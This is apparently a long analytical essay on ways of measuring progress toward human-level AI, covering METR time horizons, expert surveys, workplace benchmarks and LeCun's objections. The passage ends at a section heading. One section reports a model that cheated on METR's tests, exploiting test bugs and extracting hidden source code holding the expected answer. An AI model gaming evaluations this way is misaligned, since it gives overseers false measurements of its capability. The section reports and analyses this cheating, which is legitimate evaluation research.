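The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system works on it. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A 50% success rate doesn't mean that a system has an even chance on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

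### Why people have no single horizon

With most metrics, researchers have to test people separately to find out where they fall on the scale. METR's scale measures tasks in human working time, so a horizon of 40 hours already refers to a week of human work, but people still don't fall at any particular point on it. A person can do a one-hour task in an hour and a one-year task in a year, so the length of task they can complete depends on how much time they have.

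Kwa and colleagues tried to estimate a human horizon by treating the people METR timed as if they were another AI model. Those people could spend up to eight hours on a task, so a horizon of around eight hours would have made sense, but the result was about an hour and a half. By that measure, o3 was already better than skilled professionals. Kwa and colleagues think the figure is artificially low, partly because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess quickly or give up on a task when they could expect to earn more on another. Even in a better experiment, the horizon would have depended on how long people were allowed to work.

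The result would also depend on which people took part. Most adults can't write software, so they would fail most of METR's longer tasks however much time they had. An AI that only matched a typical adult could therefore have a very short time horizon.

An AI system also has different horizons for different kinds of task. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to other kinds of task, including driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and expects one system's horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

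### One month, one year or three years

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a definition that includes this dependence on time. A system is a *t-AGI* if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. A one-month AGI, for example, would beat most experts who had a month for each task, on most cognitive tasks. This definition sets a separate human level for each length of time, so a forecaster still has to choose which length to use.

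Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, for their forecast and gave two reasons. Ngo had argued that a one-month AGI would necessarily surpass people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also start to be useful after about a month, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn a job as they do.

Neither reason applies well to METR's metric. Ngo's system has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, while METR's only has to succeed at half of a set of software tasks, a difference that Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. The comparison with new employees is even weaker, because METR designs its tasks to need very little background knowledge. A model could therefore reach 167 hours without showing that it can learn how a particular company works.

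The AI Futures Project, which produced the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts when there will be an *automated coder*, an AI that could do all the programming at an AI company. The forecast requires an estimate of the horizon such a system would have. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, first estimated three years of human work, and in 2026 he lowered this to one year. Nobody has built an automated coder, so the estimate depends on his judgement of how well success on test tasks carries over to real programming. An automated coder also wouldn't have to match people at anything except programming.

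The blogger Zvi reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the AI Futures Project updated its forecasts again in November 2026. He points out that people who give different timelines are often forecasting different things.

### How much the choice changes the date

Suppose the best AI system has a horizon of 16 hours. The time until it reaches a longer horizon is

doubling time × log₂(chosen horizon / 16 hours)

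The table shows the result in months for three doubling times, with a working year counted as 2,000 hours. These numbers illustrate how the choice of mark affects the result and aren't a forecast.

| Chosen horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 10 | 13.5 | 24 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 | 28 | 49 |
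| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 25 | 34 | 60 |

The shortest and longest marks are 5.2 doublings apart, which is about 21 months if the doubling time is four months and three years if it is seven months. Kokotajlo cut his mark from a three-year task to a one-year task, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the four-month rate.

The doubling time matters more than the starting horizon in forecasting the horizon. Starting from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1, Kwa and colleagues calculated that the horizon would reach one month in 4.8 years at the long-run rate. Halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years.

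The estimated doubling time is fairly robust to uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons themselves 2.3 times too high or too low. The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the doubling time. When METR expanded its suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

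### What the horizon is now

In May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours, the figure in the example, unreliable. That suite had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that in January 2026 she had predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, raised her expectations but doesn't take the number literally.

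The horizon also depends on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of about three hours. Continuing the same curve gives half an hour for 95% success and less than five minutes for 99%. METR can't measure such high success rates properly, because a few faulty tasks would distort the result. The 80% horizon has doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, so a forecaster who requires 80% success would add about nine months to every date in the four-month column.

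METR's human times come from people who had never seen the code. To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the software. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor an hour and a half. AI models failed at it in all 30 attempts. Overall, the models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'.

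A 16-hour horizon might therefore correspond to between one and three hours of work by someone who knows the code. Existing knowledge should save a smaller share of the time on longer tasks, because someone who spends a month on a project learns a lot about it along the way.

Another bias makes the horizons too short. METR calculates the length of a task only from the times of people who succeeded, which leaves out the hours that others spent failing. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

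### When a model cheats on the test

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness (METR, 2026). METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

The result depends on how METR treats those attempts. The last column shows how long the horizon would then take to reach 167 hours if it doubled every four months.

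| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Months to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 15.5 |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 5 |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already passed |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The middle interval runs from under two working days to over five working years. METR concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol probably wasn't far ahead of other leading models, which is a good reason to doubt the highest value.

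METR normally counts cheating as failure, which seems sensible for an employer who needs the work done properly. But this rule may understate capability, because a model that took a shortcut might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success gives a model credit for a task it may not be able to do, and using longer tasks won't settle which rule is right.

### Longer tasks and messier work

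METR released an updated plot in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

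Longer tasks should help with the 16-hour limit, but they also make it harder to measure how long people take, because few people can spend months on a test task just to be timed. The judgement tasks raise a different problem, because two tasks that take a person equally long may differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system.

Kwa and colleagues rated the tasks in the earlier suite on 16 kinds of *messiness*, such as whether the situation changes while the system works or whether mistakes are hard to undo. Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points. Models improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, which is some evidence that the trend holds for messier work. But the average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

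Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the trend doesn't hold for real work. He finds much shorter horizons in data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Such data is better evidence about usefulness at work than any test suite provides. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, though, and staff may give harder jobs to a model as they come to trust it, which would hide some of its improvement.

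### Whether the horizon has to become infinite

Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI would have an infinite horizon if it could complete every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 50%, because its success rate would not fall below 50% at any task length. A horizon that grows exponentially is still finite after any number of doublings. So if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must at some point start growing faster than exponentially.

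One way for this to happen is for each doubling to take less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The total time for infinitely many doublings is

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

Starting from 16 hours, the horizon reaches one month after about 12 months, one year after 21 months and three years after 24 months. The choice of threshold matters less than it did with steady doubling because the later doublings happen so quickly.

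When the horizon becomes infinite depends heavily on the 10% figure. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last instead, the total is 80 months, and if the doublings don't get shorter, the horizon never becomes infinite. But the horizon reaches one month after about 12 months with the 10% reduction, 13 with 5% and 13.5 with none. With intervals as wide as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, a year of measurements couldn't distinguish these three cases.

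Later doublings may be easier, because someone who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, while going from one minute to two may require learning to plan at all. AI could also speed up its own development. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and Newsroom America mentions a November 2026 study in which METR claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But developers may run short of computing power, which would slow the trend.

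The measurements so far provide little support for a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential fitted the data up to early 2025 very well and that a hyperbola, which has such a date, fitted poorly. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gave GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes, and a commenter replied that this was strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours by the end of 2025. It is evidence against that curve, but a gentler faster-than-exponential curve could still be right.

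*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) suggests that the shorter doubling time since 2024 may partly reflect how difficulty changes with task length, rather than the beginning of an acceleration. Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024, which may explain some of the fast growth. Outside that stretch, difficulty rises by about the same amount with each doubling, which doesn't suggest that doublings get easier as tasks get longer.

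The argument for an infinite horizon also assumes a very demanding standard for human-level AI. People often fail at long tasks, and on many of METR's longer tasks, fewer than half of human attempts succeeded. An AI that matched those people's success rate at every task length would have a finite 50% horizon. To compare it with people fairly, testers would need to know the human success rate at each length as well as how long successful people took.

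An AI with a finite horizon might also complete long projects by dividing them up. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. Many year-long projects fall between a collection of separate problems like this and a single problem that nobody can split. If an AI could divide a project into week-long pieces and coordinate the work, it could finish the project with a one-week horizon on the pieces.

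## The share of human work AI can do

METR's time horizon expresses capability in hours of human labour, but its tasks come mostly from software work. Other definitions use the share of all human work that AI could take over. An obvious threshold for human-level AI on this kind of metric is 100%, or at least "most", but the people who use it disagree about what to count and who should judge whether the AI has done the work.

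### Most work, every task or every occupation

Nils Nilsson, one of the early AI researchers, proposed an *employment test* in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005). To pass, programs must perform the jobs that people ordinarily do. The test measures progress towards human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson hoped for systems that could learn a job through teaching and practice, as people do, rather than having engineers build a separate program for every job.

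The share of human work AI can do depends on when the list of jobs was made. Most American workers farmed in 1800, and machinery has since taken over most of that labour. Farm machines would score high on a test based on the jobs of 1800, though nobody considers those machines intelligent. If testers keep updating the list, jobs disappear from it once machines do them, so the share can stay low even as machines do more.

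Under OpenAI's charter, AGI has to work largely on its own and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value, but the charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to workers, hours or pay. Suppose an economy has 80 drivers who earn $50,000 each and 20 surgeons who earn $400,000 each. An AI that outperforms every driver but no surgeon can do 80% of the jobs, which account for only a third of the pay.

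AI Impacts' expert surveys avoid this ambiguity by asking about all work. They define *high-level machine intelligence* as the point when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Full automation of labor* applies the same standard to every occupation.

Both definitions exclude anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Respondents estimate when machines could do the work, whether or not anyone would use them.

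*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 survey that used a less demanding mark. To meet it, machines had to perform more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, regardless of cost.

Muehlhauser gave a more detailed definition in a 2015 study for Open Philanthropy. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, after at most six months of training. It can cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker, or $500 million a year for a $50,000 job. He suggested changing these numbers to suit the purpose. Someone interested in the job market might require 70% of occupations at the cost of a human worker, while someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and allow any cost.

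| Definition | Work the AI must do | Standard | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Jobs people ordinarily do | Acceptable performance | None stated |
| OpenAI's charter | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans | None stated |
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
| Full automation of labor | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than human workers |
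| Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median paid worker | None stated |
| Muehlhauser | 95% of listed occupations | As good as the median paid worker | 10,000 times human cost |

These definitions also leave open who should judge the work. Workers know their own jobs best, but their estimates differ widely. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, which published the study. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least four-fifths of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Some of this gap must come from differences between their jobs, since an AI company employs far more programmers than nurses or roofers. But the staff also expected faster progress in general. Of the staff, 91% thought AI would be able to make a Nobel-level discovery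 by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults.

### Why experts put the two marks decades apart

AI researchers expect full automation of labor to become feasible much later than high-level machine intelligence, though it should become feasible no later. An occupation is a collection of tasks, or one big task, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the results of the surveys from 2016 to 2023. The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest survey. Each date is the year by which the respondents' combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the mark is feasible.

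| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Two newspapers could use the same 2024 survey to report that experts expect human-level AI by 2042 or by 2098.

The gap probably doesn't come from asking different kinds of people. AI Impacts randomly assigned participants to answer a question about either tasks or occupations. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about tasks and 774 about occupations. Chance differences between groups that large can't plausibly explain a gap of 69 years. The surveys also don't show individual researchers contradicting themselves, because each participant answered only one of the two questions. Someone who saw both might notice the inconsistency and give similar dates.

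Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. One plausible cause is what respondents had to think about first. Before giving a date for all occupations, the occupation group forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The task group had considered specific tasks such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, most of which researchers expected machines to do within ten years. Respondents expected machines to take longer to replace surgeons and AI researchers than to do any of the specific tasks. If people generalized from the examples they had just considered, the occupation group would give later dates.

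The word "task" may also suggest something narrow and well specified. A job includes unwritten responsibilities, such as noticing when a customer has asked for the wrong thing. Some respondents may have assumed that tasks are mental work and that occupations include physical work, which would add the time needed to build good robots to their forecasts for occupations.

Another possibility is that "full automation of labor" makes people think of adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes this mistake by saying the occupation mark requires economic deployment as well as capability. If people who study these forecasts can misread the question, respondents in a hurry can too.

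In addition, only the task group had to assume that no major disruption would interrupt science. This difference could explain the gap only if many researchers expected a disruption severe enough to delay AI by decades, which seems unlikely.

The exact size of the gap is unreliable. Half the respondents estimated the probability of reaching a mark within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others estimated the years by which the probability would be 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, the first method put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while the second put the same mark 17 years away. A date like 2116 is also far beyond the 50 years that the first group considered, so it depends heavily on the curve that the analysts fitted to the answers. In fitting it, they assumed that the event is certain to happen eventually, which some respondents may not believe.

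Researchers seem less sensitive to changes that should matter more. The 2019 survey required only 90% of tasks and set no limit on cost, but its forecast was 2060. Using the same method of analysis, Zhang and colleagues got 2058 from the 2016 answers about *every* task. They also asked 49 people from the 2016 survey about the stricter mark again, and this group's forecast was 2076. That is later than 2060, as it should be, but the group is too small to support much of a conclusion.

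*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends pooling the task and occupation answers, which gives a date of 2073 for the 2023 survey. Pooling reflects the uncertainty about how wording affects the answers. But the two questions produce incompatible dates, and their average doesn't forecast either milestone, so someone who needs to know when AI could replace surgeons can't learn that from it.

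The latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. It collected its answers in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. According to Portfolio, the organizers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got a response rate of about 10%. They think the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in the conferences and journal it was drawn from. The answers also predate the models of 2025 and 2026, so they may not reflect what researchers think now.

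### Why "5% of the way" doesn't mean centuries

Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson informally asked around 15 experts how far AI had come, rather than when it would reach human level. They compared the last twenty years of progress in their subfield with the distance that remained to human-level abilities. He thought a typical answer was 5% to 10% of that distance.

The simplest extrapolation divides the years elapsed by the fraction of the distance to human level covered in that time. If a field covered 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance would take 400 years, so 380 remain. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) did this calculation for each of Hanson's experts and found a median of 372 years from 2020, or the year 2392. The method assumes that progress continues at its average past rate and that human-level AI arrives when the median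 subfield reaches human level.

The same method gives very different results with other people. The 2016 survey asked researchers how much of the distance their area had covered since they started working in it, and AI Impacts calculated the median time remaining from 2020:

| Respondents in the 2016 survey | Median years remaining |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 36 |
| Less than 10 years in the area | 24 |
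| At least 10 years | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 142 |

If progress had been steady, the estimates wouldn't depend on experience. Suppose a field needs 100 years in total and is 40 years in. Someone who joined 10 years ago, when 70 years of work remained, has seen a seventh of it done. Dividing 10 by a seventh gives 70 years, of which 60 remain. Someone who joined 20 years ago has seen a quarter of 80 years of work done, and also calculates that 60 years remain. The survey answers depend strongly on experience, which suggests that most of the progress was recent. Only eight people had worked in their area for 20 years or more, so the 142-year figure is rough, but the difference between 24 and 86 years comes from larger groups. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents also said that progress was accelerating.

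The forecast is much shorter if progress accelerates. If a measure of progress doubles every two years and reaches 5% of its target after 20 years, it needs a little over four more doublings to reach the target, which take less than nine years. A linear forecast gives 380 years. Both forecasts start from 5% in 20 years, so that figure alone isn't enough to tell which is right.

Growth in computing power makes the linear reading especially hard to defend. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before Hanson began asking. If the next 372 years are supposed to resemble those decades, they include more than 18 further thousandfold increases, which multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶. Cotra's evolution anchor, which counts the computation in every nervous system in history, is only about 10¹⁸ times GPT-3's training run. Even if researchers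 lack ideas rather than computation, it's hard to believe that so much computation would take them only from 5% to 100%.

The 2023 survey repeated the question, and the median extrapolation was 19 years, close to the 24 years that respondents gave for every task and far from the 93 they gave for every occupation. This is some reason to take the earlier date more seriously, but the extrapolation also assumes steady progress, an assumption that the earlier surveys undermine.

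### Comparing AI with professionals

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by giving AI systems real work. OpenAI's GDPval test, published in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Its tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Judges compare the AI's work with an experienced professional's without knowing which is which. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties.

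According to a 2026 column in Infobae, an Argentine news site, OpenAI found that GPT-4o scored 12.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, released little more than a year later, scored 47.6%. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

An AI that only matched human professionals would score a little above 50% on this scale, because ties count in the AI's favour. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% of comparisons, for a score of 55%. They would have to tie in about 42% of comparisons to reach the 70.9% that GPT-5.2's developer reported for it. So unless ties are very common, the developer's figure implies that GPT-5.2 had passed the professionals on these tasks.

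The testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes a separate ranking based on GDPval. The firm used the human professional as the fixed point of its scale until September 2026, when it switched to an AI model. The change makes sense for comparing AI systems that are all improving, but the ranking no longer has a built-in human reference point.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI takes over work in sudden jumps on narrow sets of tasks or improves gradually across many tasks at once. The study used more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's descriptions of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI work from people experienced in those jobs. It found mostly gradual improvement. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60% of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70%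 by the third quarter of 2025. If this trend continues, models will complete most text-based tasks at a minimally sufficient standard 88% to 97% of the time by 2030.

Gradual improvement helps forecasters extrapolate, but a success rate of 70% doesn't mean that AI can take over 70% of the work. AI could succeed every time at 70% of the tasks, or 70% of the time at every task. An employer could hand over most of the tasks in the first case, but might not hand over any in the second. Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that involve text and that a language model could plausibly help with, so even a score of 100% would leave out a great deal of human work.

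### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, gives a much lower estimate of what AI can do. It consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture, product design and video animation. The projects took people about 29 hours each on average. Evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

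The best system at launch, an agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%) to that standard. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied almost half of its comparisons on GDPval. The index's launch scores probably underestimate what AI can do now, since they predate the models of 2026, but they are useful for comparing the two tests because the systems were from the same period.

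Much of the difference comes from the size of the job. Suppose a project has 20 parts, the client needs all of them, and the AI does each part properly 85% of the time. If the failures are independent, the AI delivers a complete project only 0.85²⁰, or about 4%, of the time. The same system would score 85% on a test that graded each part separately and about 4% on one that graded whole projects. Real failures aren't independent, and a good worker catches and fixes mistakes, but a system that can't do this reliably will do much worse on whole projects than on their parts.

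The tests also cover different kinds of work. GDPval's tasks come with complete instructions, and the result is often a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Many of the freelance projects require an animation, a 3D model or a working game. Language models in 2025 could write a good report but had trouble even checking whether an animation looked right.

The judges also answer different questions. GDPval's win rate doesn't show how bad the AI's losses are. Two models could each win or tie half their comparisons, with one producing slightly weaker work in the other half and the other producing files that nobody could use. They would get the same score, but clients would accept far more work from the first. The Remote Labor Index measures acceptance directly. Its human mark is also somewhat artificial, because the freelancer's own work sets the standard and people therefore score 100% by definition.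 Another freelancer with the same instructions would probably fail some of the projects.

The Remote Labor Index is the better guide for deciding whether to replace a freelancer with an AI. GDPval is more useful for estimating how much AI could help a professional who divides up the work, writes the instructions and checks the results. Neither percentage is the share of human work that AI can do, because both tests leave out most physical work, as well as work that depends on long relationships with colleagues and customers.

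### When AI matches the last occupation

Even a perfect measure of this share would be an awkward marker of human-level AI. Muehlhauser pointed out that by the time AI matches people in the last occupation, it will probably be vastly better than people at many or most of the others. Grace made a similar point about individual skills.

An AI might match accountants in 2030 and plumbers in 2045. Under the "every occupation" definition, it would become human-level in 2045, after 15 years of improving at accounting beyond human level. Most of the effects on accountants, and perhaps on the whole economy, would have come long before then. Lowering the threshold from 100% of occupations to 95% would prevent a few unusually difficult jobs from deciding the date, but the AI would still be far above human level in many of the other occupations.

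Muehlhauser therefore expected AI to "woosh" past most milestones of this kind, so that people would barely notice a period when it was roughly human-level. He allowed an exception if the abilities that matter most for improving AI were the last to reach human level. Otherwise, AI could start speeding up its own development before it could do every job, and a forecaster who extended the earlier trend in the share of jobs it could do would predict too late a date for it to do them all.

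The ability to do all human work is more useful as an upper bound for human-level AI than as a description of it. An AI that can do every human job has certainly matched people at paid work, but an AI could be as capable as any individual person long before that, since no individual can do every job.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

Under OpenAI's original partnership with Microsoft, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology didn't extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had built it. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. The companies reportedly agreed to define AGI by a $100 billion profit threshold, which would at least have been measurable.

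In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. They also extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Some payments still depended on the panel's decision, and the panel would have had to work out what "most economically valuable work" meant.

The companies revised the agreement again in April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would now continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. These terms were already in place when OpenAI's president spoke of an "AGI era" that September.

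## Whether machine-learning systems have a human level at all

Each of the metrics so far has trouble with its human mark, and more testing would fix only part of it. Some critics conclude that machine-learning systems have no human level to find. They get there in three ways:

- *Out of reach:* systems of this kind will never acquire some human ability, however large they get.
- *Skipped:* by the time systems match people at their weakest ability, they are far ahead at most others, so they are never roughly human-level.
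- *Indeterminate:* "human-level" is too vague or contested for there to be a fact about which systems qualify.

### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, makes the best-known argument that an ability is out of reach. His argument applies only to large language models (LLMs). In May 2025 he said that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. His company builds *world models*, which learn from video and other sensor data to predict the results of actions and plan with those predictions. He hopes they will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). If he is right, forecasters are extending the wrong trend, but another kind of machine-learning system could still reach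 human level.

According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he told a conference in February 2026 that all public text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, and that a child takes in about as much visual information in four years. That is about 1.7 megabytes a second over roughly 16,000 waking hours. He concluded from the two totals that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence.

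Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child sees nearly the same thing from one moment to the next, while text often condenses what people took years to find out. People born blind receive none of this visual data and are still as intelligent as anyone else. Many leading models also train on more than text. GPT-5 earned points for vision and hearing on the AGI Score, while GPT-4 earned none for either.

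LeCun also argues that the LLM method suits language because language is discrete. A model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but it can't list every possible next frame of a video. He adds that an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, and that LLMs can't do so.

A further argument appears in a paper he co-wrote. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, say that the errors of models that generate one token at a time grow exponentially with length. The formula, from one of LeCun's lectures, is

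P(correct) = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

where *e* is the chance of an error at each step and *n* is the number of steps. If *e* is 1%, the chance of getting through 100 steps without an error is 37%.

Compounding errors don't put a ceiling on what a model can do. The success rate falls to 50% at about 0.69/*e* steps, where *e* is the error rate per step. That is 69 steps for an error rate of 1% and about 690 for 0.1%, so reducing the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task ten times longer. METR's estimated time horizons rose from 39 minutes for o1 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and an 18-fold drop in the error rate would account for that. Models can also often notice and fix their own errors, which the formula assumes they can't do.

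### What the results of 2026 do to it

GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, even with the less favourable harness, is the strongest evidence against LeCun's claim about consequences. A player has to discover what each key does and then plan with that knowledge, so a model that does this well can probably predict the results of its actions. But the games take place on a grid with fixed rules, so the score isn't evidence against LeCun's claim about noisy, continuous data.

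LeCun now relies mainly on that claim. In July 2026 he said that LLMs can pass the bar exam and write code but are "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as industrial sensor data, according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*. He pointed out that there are still no domestic robots and no level-five self-driving cars, which could drive anywhere a person can.

These are real gaps, but they don't show that a larger or better-trained model couldn't close them. They may also be irrelevant to a forecast of human-level AI, which usually covers only cognitive tasks. A forecaster who excludes physical work can't treat the lack of household robots as evidence that AI is far from human level.

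LeCun's wording has also varied. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes a 2022 essay in which he and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if trained until the heat death of the universe. Brown University (2026) reports that in an April lecture he treated LLMs as essentially a dead end. In June, though, he told an audience that better language models could be one path, but "kind of a slow way", which describes a delay rather than a permanent limit.

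An LLM that could run a household robot in unfamiliar homes, or monitor a factory's sensors as well as a trained operator does, would count against LeCun's claim. But developers would probably train such a system on video and might add a separate model to control movement. LeCun could then credit those additions rather than the LLM. To make his claim testable, he would have to say in advance which additions turn an LLM into something else.

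The best general reply is that weak abilities improve, and that people have often mistaken the limits of current systems for permanent ones. Epoch AI cites a 2013 economics paper predicting that computers would handle only tasks for which a programmer could write the rules. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do that didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. These examples are a good reason to distrust confident claims about permanent limits, but they can't show that every remaining limit will be overcome. GPT-5 still scored zero for storing long-term memories, as GPT-4 had.

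### The claim that no machine could do it

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) claims that AGI is impossible for any machine, a much broader claim than LeCun's. It responds to the argument that a computer could do anything a brain does because brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems. Supporters often cite the universal approximation theorems, according to which, roughly, a large enough neural network can match any continuous function as closely as one likes.

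The theorems prove only that such a network exists, not that training would find it or that anyone could afford a computer big enough to run it, so they don't show that AGI is feasible. But the failure of this argument doesn't show that AGI is impossible. The essay also cites audits that found flaws in AI benchmarks. If the audits are right, current systems are less capable than their scores suggest, but that is little evidence about later systems.

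Epoch AI treats the brain as evidence of what resources are enough. It estimates that a network could match the brain at any cognitive task if it had a brain's computing speed, a lifetime's worth of computation and training data, and the right learning algorithm. That algorithm should take up far less than 100 megabytes, because the human genome is small. Epoch AI thinks that, for most tasks, developers already have everything except the algorithm. This makes it hard to believe that machine-learning systems could never reach human level, though it doesn't establish how long the algorithm will take to find or whether it will resemble an LLM.

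### Systems that skip human level

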